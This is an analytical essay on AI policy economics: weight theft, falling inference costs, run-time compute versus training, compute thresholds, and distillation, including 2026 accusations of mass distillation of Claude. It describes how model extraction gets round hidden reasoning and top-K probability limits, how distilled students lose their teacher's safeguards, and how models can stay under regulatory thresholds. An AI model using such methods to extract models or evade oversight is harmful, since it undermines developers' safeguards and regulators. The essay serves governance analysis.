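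Ord's argument is a good description of how an ordinary company, which seldom steals weights, chooses between renting a closed model by the token and running an open one. A company that handles customer enquiries all day cares mainly about c, so free weights that are expensive to run have little appeal.

Stolen weights also become less valuable to a competing laboratory over time, because customers move to newer models even though the old one still answers as well as it did at launch. Zhang and colleagues tracked every model version sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. A frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and three quarters after twenty weeks. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share. A laboratory that stole a five-month-old model to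 sell access to it would therefore be selling a model that most of these customers had already left.

Zhang and colleagues note that the market grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so a version still on sale after a year earned about as much as before, despite having a much smaller share of the market. They add that large companies with negotiated contracts, which don't appear in the data, probably switch more slowly. Even so, a laboratory that wants to sell access to a stolen model falls in the bottom row of the table, where N is large, and its product ages quickly. It may gain more from studying the model, which takes far fewer chips than serving customers.

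How much computing power a rival state needs depends on which part of the state uses the model. If the government wants AI throughout its economy, running the model costs far more than training it, and getting the weights for free saves perhaps 1% of the total. Its intelligence service, however, may have only a few thousand tasks that matter, such as finding flaws in foreign power grids. For those tasks the state needs few answers and has a very large budget, so it could easily pay a hundred times the usual price for each one. Ord's argument is therefore weakest for the uses of stolen weights that governments fear most.

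### The smallest set of chips that will run a model

To run at a normal speed, a model's weights have to fit into the fast memory of the chips that run it. This sets a minimum amount of hardware, however few questions the user has. The calculation so far has left out this minimum because it treats running costs as something a user can buy one task at a time.

Someone holding a model's weights needs at least enough chips to fit the weights in memory. Engineers often store each parameter, another word for a weight, in one byte, so a model with 750 billion parameters takes up 750 gigabytes (GB). An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so this model needs at least ten of them. A model with 3 trillion parameters needs 38. The chips also need room for the key-value cache of earlier tokens, so a practical system needs more than this minimum.

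Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is a real example at this scale. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that it ranked fourth in the world on one widely used index of model quality. Moonshot compressed its 2.8 trillion parameters to about half a byte each. The files total about 1.56 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (爱范儿, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. Twenty chips with 80 GB of memory each could barely hold them, but Moonshot recommends a system of at least 64 accelerators.

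K3 also shows that a design can reduce the arithmetic per answer without reducing the memory requirement. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters are divided among 896 groups, called experts. For each token, the software picks 16 experts, so only about 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total, take part in the calculation. This greatly reduces c. But the next token may need different experts, so all 896 have to stay in memory. As 爱范儿 points out, the design saves computation but does not make K3 a 104-billion-parameter model.

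A home-made cluster would work poorly. Holding the K3 files would take at least 25 Mac minis with 64 GB of memory each, and these would lack the fast connections that data-centre chips use to exchange data. Newer data-centre chips make the task easier because they have more memory. Each Nvidia B300 has more than three times the memory of an H100, and Kimi's model card lists a Dell server with B300 chips as a compatible platform.

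Buying the 64 top-end accelerators recommended for running K3 would cost more than 17 million yuan, or about $2.4 million at seven yuan to the dollar, according to 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, a commentary for Chinese business readers. At full load the cards alone would draw about 45 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary home's electricity supply. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output to use K3 through its own service, and the commentary estimates that a small or medium-sized company would pay a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of yuan a month. At 50,000 yuan a month, a company would take 28 years to spend 17 million. Running K3 in-house therefore makes sense mainly for cloud providers, which can keep the chips in use by serving many customers, and for large organisations that can't let their data leave their premises.

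The minimum is much less of an obstacle for someone who rents chips. Renting 64 Nvidia H800s, an older chip with 80 GB of memory, would cost about $16,000 to $32,000 for a week at the hourly price Denain and Wu assumed. The newer chips that suit K3 best would cost more, and the renter would need a willing provider, but many criminal organisations could afford it. Whether export rules cover a rental this small depends on their licence threshold. A patient user could also keep part of the model in cheaper, slower memory and wait much longer for each answer.

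Smaller versions of a model need far less computing power. DeepSeek released R1 along with six smaller distilled models, which have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the full R1, with 671 billion, needs nine 80 GB chips, while the 70-billion version just fits on one. A single Mac mini could run the versions with 7 or 14 billion, and 爱范儿 notes that most people who said they were running DeepSeek at home were using one of these. Someone with one computer therefore gets a weaker model, and how much weaker depends on how much of the full model's ability distillation preserves. Moonshot published no such small versions of K3.

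### Running costs fall quickly

Ord assumes that a hundredfold rise in running costs will last. But once a model can do a task at a high price, other models usually learn to do it more cheaply.

The newest large measurement comes from Epoch AI. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) is a shorter summary. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI o3 model could answer questions from a hard science exam with 75% accuracy for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that accuracy for about 0.04 cents each, about 1/725 of the price.

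The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one to offer an ability, until competitors and better technology bring the price down. Part of the early drop may therefore be a fall in profit margins, which doesn't help someone who already holds the weights and pays only for chips.

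Gundlach and colleagues found a smaller fall, of five- to tenfold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. They measured the cost of running whole tests, which accounts for reasoning models using more tokens. To separate the effect of better technology from that of stronger competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can offer, leaving little room to overcharge. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, a decline of about threefold a year remained, which they attribute to better algorithms. Epoch AI's older *LLM inference price trends* found falls of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, but it measured the price per token and so missed the growing length of answers.

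Economists who study the whole market, rather than the cheapest model at each level, find slower declines. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the quality-adjusted price of inference falls about 70% a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses an index of 21,024 posted prices to estimate a fall of about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall in the last six months. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task. As he says, this is weak evidence against Epoch AI's figure, because his per-task data use token counts measured once, in mid-2026, and cover only a few of the cheapest models that Epoch AI tracked.

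The following table applies these rates to the user in the earlier example whose running bill rose to $100 million and whose saving fell to 50%. It assumes that T, the cost of training an equivalent model, also falls fourfold a year, the rate given in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. T therefore drops from $100 million to about $6 million in two years.

| Measurement | Yearly fall in the running cost | Time to undo a hundredfold rise | Share saved by holding weights after two years |
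|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 1.8 years | 91% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 2 to 2.9 years | 61% to 86% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.3-fold | 3.8 years | 41% |
| Zhu | 1.7-fold | 9 years | 15% |

Ord's conclusion weakens each year if running costs fall faster than training costs, because the share that the weights save rises again, and it strengthens if running costs fall more slowly. For dangerous uses, the faster rates of decline are the better guide, because a small group can pick the cheapest model that is good enough, whatever the average customer pays. A task list that costs such a group $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years at Roodman and Bye's rate and about $360,000 at Zhu's.

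Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), a direct reply to Ord, makes a similar case. It compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, and although each token cost more, the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Inference costs fall as developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more briefly and find ways to produce each token with less computation, and as chips get cheaper. In the reply's example, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after if costs fell tenfold each year.

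Most of this progress doesn't lower the cost of running a model whose weights someone already has. Zhu found that the posted prices of individual models barely moved, and that overall prices fell because new models entered the market. Someone who stole a model in 2025 and kept running it would benefit from some software improvements and from better chips, whose performance per dollar Epoch AI says has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, better chips alone would take more than eleven years to offset a hundredfold rise in running costs.

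Holders of old weights can, however, switch to newer open models, which are free to download. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 open models made up much of the low and middle price range among the best-value models on a hard science test, while closed models led at the expensive end. The small group's running costs therefore fall mainly when new open models are released. This counts against Ord's conclusion about open-weight models in particular. A model that is too expensive to run may not spread a capability much in its first year, but a cheaper successor can spread it in the second or third.

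Inference costs may start to fall more slowly. Epoch AI notes that below some number of parameters, a model is probably too small to be a good general agent, however well its developer trains it. Heavily distilled models also seem to fail more often on unfamiliar tasks, and benchmarks tend to overstate their abilities. The cost of helping someone through a long, messy project may therefore fall more slowly than the cost of answering exam questions.

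Users who always need the newest model don't benefit in the same way, because each new model tends to cost more to run than the last. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on these tests rose threefold to eighteenfold a year, as the models became larger and reasoned for longer. Ord's argument fits these users much better. A state that wants to match the best American models across its economy has to pay a lot for computing every year, even if it steals each new model's weights, while a small group that needs only last year's abilities can wait for the price to fall.

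## How far extra computing at run time can replace training

The cost formula treats the cost of a task as fixed, but users can choose to spend more on computing for each task. How close this can bring an older open model to the newest closed one depends on the method, the task and how well the developer has trained the model to use the extra computing.

### Ways to spend more on one task

The simplest way to use more computing on a question is to have the model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers, as models such as o1 do. This helps because each new token can draw on everything the model has written so far.

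A user can also run a model on the same question many times and use a checker, such as a set of software tests, a program that verifies proofs or another model, to choose among the answers. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for 100 attempts and more than 99% for 500.

A flawed checker limits this gain. If about 100 of 10,000 attempts are correct, a checker that accepts all of them and 1% of the wrong answers will also pass about 99 wrong ones. The user can't tell them apart, and more attempts don't raise the share that are correct. Even a perfect checker doesn't help if the model never solves the problem.

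Teams of agents combine both methods. One copy of the model divides a job into parts and passes them to other copies, which search the web, run code, read the results and try again. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that such a system's ability depends as much on the software connecting the steps as on the model. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives the example of a hacking agent built on a model that, on its own and at a standard budget, scores below the level considered dangerous. The agent lists a target's weak points, tries attacks and looks up newly disclosed vulnerabilities.

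The poster adds that one such task can involve hundreds of calls to the model, and that total inference compute can far exceed training compute. Exceeding training compute takes a great many tasks. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token, so at two operations per parameter, 300 calls of 10,000 tokens each take about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a millionth of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run.

### Where the gains are largest and where they stop

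Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined progress on four measures of ability. On three of them, reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Developers can use these checks to train a model, and users can use them to choose among its attempts.

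The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such tight limits. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change in the trend.

Spending more at run time may not help, even when results are easy to check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had agents try to improve NanoGPT, a small program for training language models, where anyone can measure an improvement. The agents spent more than $10,000, but METR (2026) put their "expenditure horizon", a measure of ability in dollars of research spending, at between $0 and $3,000. These preliminary runs suggest that much of the spending produced little improvement.

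Ord notes that current methods often reach a plateau beyond which extra computing doesn't help, and that raising the plateau takes substantial research and engineering. Developers do this work and sell the result. A small group with an old open model has to accept that model's plateau or wait for somebody to publish a better model.

### The exchange rate between training and inference

In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated how much training a user can replace by using more computing at run time. According to Ord, they found that ten times as much inference on a task improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, though the gains often level off after a few factors of ten. The estimate predates reasoning models, so it is best read as a rough historical guide.

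Ord also gives an example in which a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by using 10,000 times more inference. The table shows the result of applying the 2023 rate repeatedly, as a check on this example.

| Extra inference | Equivalent extra pre-training | A 10²⁴ FLOP model then performs like one trained with |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 to 10 times | 3 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
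| 100 times | 9 to 100 times | 9 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1,000 times | 27 to 1,000 times | 3 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 10,000 times | 81 to 10,000 times | 8 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ FLOP |

Ord's example falls inside the range, with each tenfold increase in run-time computing equivalent to about 5.6 times more pre-training. But it depends on the gains continuing through four tenfold increases. If they stop after two, the model will at best match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and it may not match one trained with 10²⁵.

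The price also limits who can do this. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, 10,000 times as many is 10 million tokens, which costs $150 per question at Moonshot's price for K3.

More recent evidence compares models that share the same pre-training. Developers measure pre-training by its loss, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*), so a lower loss is better. A loss of 0.904 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 40% on a typical step.

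*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, compares such losses with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scores 130 on this index. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

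| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had much stronger pre-training than GPT-4o and gained 10 points. The reasoning models o1 and o3 gained 15.5 and 22 points with almost no extra pre-training. But they also went through heavy reinforcement learning, which taught them to use long chains of reasoning well, so running GPT-4o for longer would not match o3. The figures show that reinforcement learning and long reasoning together can replace a lot of pre-training, but not how much a user could gain from inference alone.

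The same problem affects Caparelli Piochi's main example. DeepSeek's R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Both models reason at length, so the match is better evidence that DeepSeek trained R1 with relatively little compute than that inference can replace training. The poster's other finding, that smaller models with extended reasoning can beat models fourteen times larger running at standard settings, is more relevant.

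Developers also spend more on training to save on inference. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that the leading companies train their models on up to 100 times as much text as would be most efficient for training alone. The extra text lets a smaller model match the quality of a larger one, and the smaller model costs less to run for every customer and in every round of reinforcement learning. This makes sense for a company that expects billions of queries, but someone with only a hundred would do better to spend less on training and more on inference.

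Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against some critics' suspicion that AI progress depends on spending ever more on each task. A reader of the post proposed testing this by checking whether the cost of inference doubles faster than the length of task that models can complete.

### When the extra inference goes into training

A developer can also run a lot of inference once and use the results to train the next model. In the simplest version, synthetic data, a reasoning model writes many proofs and programs, software tests them, and the developer adds the best ones to the text for the next pre-training run. A model can also grade text written by people so that the developer can leave out the worst of it. Ord thinks this could matter a lot because developers are short of good text, rather than text in general. The internet still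 holds about thirty times as much text as OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4.

Reinforcement learning also consists largely of inference. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum comment, argues that the faster progress from reinforcement learning could be a one-time effect, because developers were rapidly increasing the compute they used for it from a low level and, with Grok 4, had almost matched the compute used for pre-training. Beyond that point, more reinforcement learning makes the total cost much higher.

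In the most ambitious version, the developer repeats two steps many times. The first, amplification, gives a model extra inference so that it performs better than it could in one pass. The second, distillation, trains a new model to match that performance without the extra inference. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch this way.

AlphaGo Zero started as a randomly initialised network that took in a board position, rated the possible moves and estimated who would win. Two copies played 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a search program used the network thousands of times to look ahead, which produced much better moves than the network's first guess. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. The improved network guided a better search in the next round, and the process repeated.

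After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, which implies about 1,160 rounds. With search, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185, while the final network rated 3,055 when it chose each move in a single pass without search. The best human players rate in the low 3,000s.

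Much of the gain from search had therefore moved into the weights. Assuming around 200 moves a game, DeepMind had run the network trillions of times in training, and anyone who copied the final weights could play like a professional by running it once per move. This is why inference during training makes weights worth more. But a thief would still have to run the search to get the best player. A 400-point Elo gap means odds of about ten to one, so with a gap of 2,130 points, the network without search would lose to the network with search about 200,000 times for each win.

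Nobody had publicly shown the full cycle working for language models when Ord wrote in October 2025. He lists several reasons it might fail, such as needing a larger model at each step or taking too long per round. It might also work only in mathematics and programming. If it does work, a company could greatly improve its best model without releasing anything, and governments would learn about the improvement late.

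### Where developers' computing goes

New figures for Claude also suggest that the final training run uses only a small part of a developer's computing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable available (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). This total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Another user replied that "most" still leaves room for the largest models to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

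A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $100 million to $200 million, or about 1% to 2% of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Most of that bill paid for other research and development. The estimate uses the rental prices that Denain and Wu assumed and about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, with each chip achieving 40% of its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

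A chip shortage would therefore hurt a developer mainly by limiting its research. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, for the same reason.

### Whether pre-training has levelled off

In his argument about weights, Ord assumed that pre-trained models would stay at about GPT-5's level or improve slowly. Many people shared this view at the time. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large runs, and points to a limited supply of good text. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, reasoning also offered developers, for a time, gains similar to those from larger runs at a tiny fraction of the cost.

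In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. Ord's assumption thus fits OpenAI's record up to the time he wrote but not after.

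There are less dramatic explanations for the curve. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once, so the steep part may reflect the company catching up. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, and that OpenAI admits its sample is small.

Anthropic's figures make a pure measurement error less likely, since they come from a different company and different data. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. The best unreleased model had reached 0.225 by November, a decline about twice as fast. Anthropic's improvement was steadier than OpenAI's, which supports gw's explanation of the sudden drop at OpenAI. Neither company's record supports the idea that pre-training has reached its limit.

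According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in Epoch AI's capabilities index. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so better reasoning could have raised scores in the years when pre-training did not improve.

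Loss can fall without larger training runs. Anthropic improved its models while keeping most of them under 10²⁶ FLOP, and Kaplan says better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in ability. Ord may therefore be partly right that compute per training run has stopped growing quickly, but pre-trained models have kept improving.

Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older finding that the pre-training compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. Its own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, which includes post-training, finds a 16- to 60-fold fall a year. Patel and Han tested published methods at a small scale and credited better data with a 12-fold gain in efficiency from 2019 to 2025 and better model designs with a 3.7-fold gain. Combined, these gains come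 to a little under twofold a year. They warn that careful data selection may matter less for very large models.

Chips still matter as algorithms improve, because some improvements help only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. A laboratory that could run only small experiments would have underestimated its advantage.

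As Nevo pointed out, a thief who steals a model's weights also gets the benefit of the secret algorithms used to train it. Anthropic might need less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model as good as a new Claude, but a laboratory without Anthropic's methods would need more, if it could do it at all.

### Rules that depend on training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶. Caputo explains that developers' ability grew predictably with the size of their training runs, so a regulator could identify dangerous models early and leave smaller companies alone. But Ansari surveyed the EU Act, a revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none mentions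 inference.

Extra inference can raise a model's abilities past the level that a training-compute threshold is meant to catch. R1 stayed below the EU's threshold and still performed like o1. It is also unclear how much of the inference done during training counts towards a threshold. Ord says that it counts towards the EU total. Caputo thinks the Act's phrase "cumulative compute used for [models'] training" would have to be read quite broadly to cover the new sources of ability.

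Algorithmic progress may weaken the controls most. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁵ in about two years. At MIRI's rates, the same drop would take seven to ten months. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on one run.

McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has urged lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, a change it expects to affect its own efficient models more than most competitors' models. The lower threshold would cover more models now, but at the faster rates of progress it would last less than a year.

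Pachocki has suggested limits based on loss as one alternative, with developers agreeing not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models counts against using loss alone, because such a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. He adds that a developer can make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. A limit on pre-training might also push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers riskier.

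Capability tests avoid these problems if they account for run-time computing. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget they will offer and test for dangerous abilities at that budget. The EU could act on the results, because its AI Act lets the Commission designate a model based on its capabilities. Ord says that SB 53 has no such option. He also suggests a lower compute threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models post-trained for long reasoning, but accepts that this would complicate the rules.

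None of this works as well for open-weight models. Whoever downloads the model decides how much run-time computing to use, so the developer can only describe what happens at the amounts it has tried. A small model trained on a stronger model's answers can stay below every compute threshold and need no extra inference, so even a careful test of run-time computing would miss this route. Caparelli Piochi leaves it outside the proposal.

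## How much capability distillation passes on

In the cost formula, distillation (training a model on a stronger one's answers) lowers T, the lowest cost of reaching a given ability, because the developer doesn't have to work out everything for itself. If a few million answers are enough to pass on most of the stronger model's ability, limits on access to leading models could do more than limits on chips. If the developer still has to do most of the work, a shortage of chips remains the larger obstacle.

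### Learning from a teacher

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. The original method, from 2015, uses the teacher's full probabilities. At each point in a text, a model gives a probability to every token it knows, often more than 100,000 of them. After the words "the patient has a fever and a", the teacher might give "cough" 60%, "rash" 25% and "headache" 10%, and spread the other 5% over everything else. Ordinary training shows the student only the word that came next. In distillation, the developer adjusts the student until all its probabilities resemble the teacher's, and measures the mismatch at each point as

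Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) is the student's. The sum is zero only when the two models agree on every token.

Only someone who can run the teacher on their own chips sees all these numbers, so this method requires the teacher's weights. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal them, as Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Some services do show the scores of the few most likely tokens. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculated how much uncertainty this leaves. A model turns each token's score s into a probability by computing eˢ and dividing by the total for all tokens. If the service shows K tokens out of V, and the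 lowest score shown is τ, the hidden tokens can add at most (V − K)e^τ to the total. With Z as the total for the tokens shown, the hidden tokens' share of the probability lies somewhere between zero and

(V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ)

If a service shows 20 of 150,000 tokens, Z is 1 and e^τ is one millionth, the hidden tokens could hold up to 13% of the probability.

A customer with access to the teacher can save its written answers, even without seeing any probabilities, and train the student to predict them token by token, as in pre-training. DeepSeek made its small versions of R1 by training open Qwen and Llama models on text R1 had written, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). The answers are most useful when they include the teacher's reasoning, so American companies have stopped showing it in full. Google hid Gemini's reasoning, which Lambert thinks was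 probably for fear of distillation, and Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher also grades the student's own attempts. This helps because a student that only imitates finished answers rarely sees the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, or how to recover from them. A developer with the teacher's weights can have the teacher score every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one score for the whole attempt. Hugging Face reports that Alibaba's Qwen team used this method to train small models in about a tenth of the GPU time of reinforcement learning, with better results. A customer without the weights can only ask the teacher to grade an answer or choose the better of two.

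A teacher model can also write exercises. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that Z.ai used Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests, and to judge other models' answers. A good exercise with an automatic test can be used for thousands of attempts in reinforcement learning, so a few teacher tokens can support a lot of training. Counts of exchanges don't show how much training each exchange supports.

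### What students gain in experiments

Hiding a model's probabilities gives it limited protection, because a student can learn from the text the model generates. Nie and colleagues used a Qwen3 model trained for mathematical reasoning as the teacher and measured how much of its special ability a student gained. Training on the scores of the most likely tokens recovered 12%, and training on the full probabilities recovered 56%, even though the student matched the teacher's probabilities almost perfectly. Training on text the teacher generated recovered 96%. The gap probably arose because they collected the probabilities only on the text of the questions, so the student never saw the teacher work through a solution.

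*The Distillation Game* (2026) measures how much the reasoning adds to the final answers. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the reasoning of three commercial models and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems in mathematics, and MATH, a set of harder problems from competitions.

| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
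| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On the easier problems, the reasoning raised the student's score by about 50 points. On the harder ones, it added only one to five points beyond training on the answers alone. The untrained model scored less than 1% on school problems, which suggests that it wasn't answering in the expected form, so part of the large gain may come from learning how to respond rather than learning mathematics. Summaries of the reasoning also helped the student, though less than the full text, which limits the protection companies get from showing only summaries.

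The student must also be large enough. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested the amplification and distillation cycle on a small scale, training a student to match in a single call the results of a procedure that calls a model between 3 and 85 times in a branching tree. A student with 1.7 billion parameters stopped improving after two passes through the data and stayed well below the teacher, even with more examples, longer training and updates to all its weights. A student with 4 billion parameters surpassed the teacher.

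The accused Chinese companies reportedly most wanted the ability to carry out long tasks, in which an agent takes many steps. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student could consult a closed model during such tasks and then learn from the advice. The full method scored 59.8, compared with 52.1 when the student learned from its own earlier successes without consulting the closed model, and 55.4 when it imitated the adviser's responses rather than having its own attempts scored. Access to the closed model therefore added about eight points, and plain imitation lost about four of them. The trained student, with 9 billion parameters, solved 30.3% of a set of outside software tasks, almost the same share as a larger model of its generation.

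Feedback from a stronger teacher can make a student worse. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), researchers had two much stronger models grade a student's attempts at programming problems, and the feedback from each lowered the student's score. They then trained the student on 1,110 of the stronger teacher's solutions, to bring the two closer together, and repeated the experiment. The student scored 7.58 before the teacher's feedback and 7.05 after four rounds, a difference that could be due to chance. A teacher that works very differently from the student may reward steps that the student cannot build on.

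These experiments used small students, while the companies in the dispute train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. A larger student can hold more of what the teacher knows, and it starts from better pre-training. There is little public evidence about distillation at that scale. Anthropic reports significant gains from distillation in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories collected, but gives no figures.

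Laboratories have used data sets of very different sizes. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Lambert puts the usual size of a full fine-tuning set at around a million questions with good answers. Far fewer examples can change how a model describes itself. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that open models trained on a teacher's answers to 1,000 everyday questions often began to call themselves Claude or GPT, even though every answer that named a model or company had been removed. A Chinese model that says it is Claude has therefore probably learned from some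 of Claude's text, but this is very weak evidence of how much.

Distilled models don't seem to inherit their teacher's safeguards. Anthropic found in its own tests that a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. It says Claude's robust safeguards do not carry over to the student. If a laboratory then publishes the student's weights, a small malicious group can get these abilities without an account with the teacher's developer.

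### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had been distilling their models, according to Lawfare. Google described one operation that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini. On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses and request metadata, in DeepSeek's case to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

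On April 23, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also wrote that foreign organisations, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. He added that the resulting models sell for less but do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

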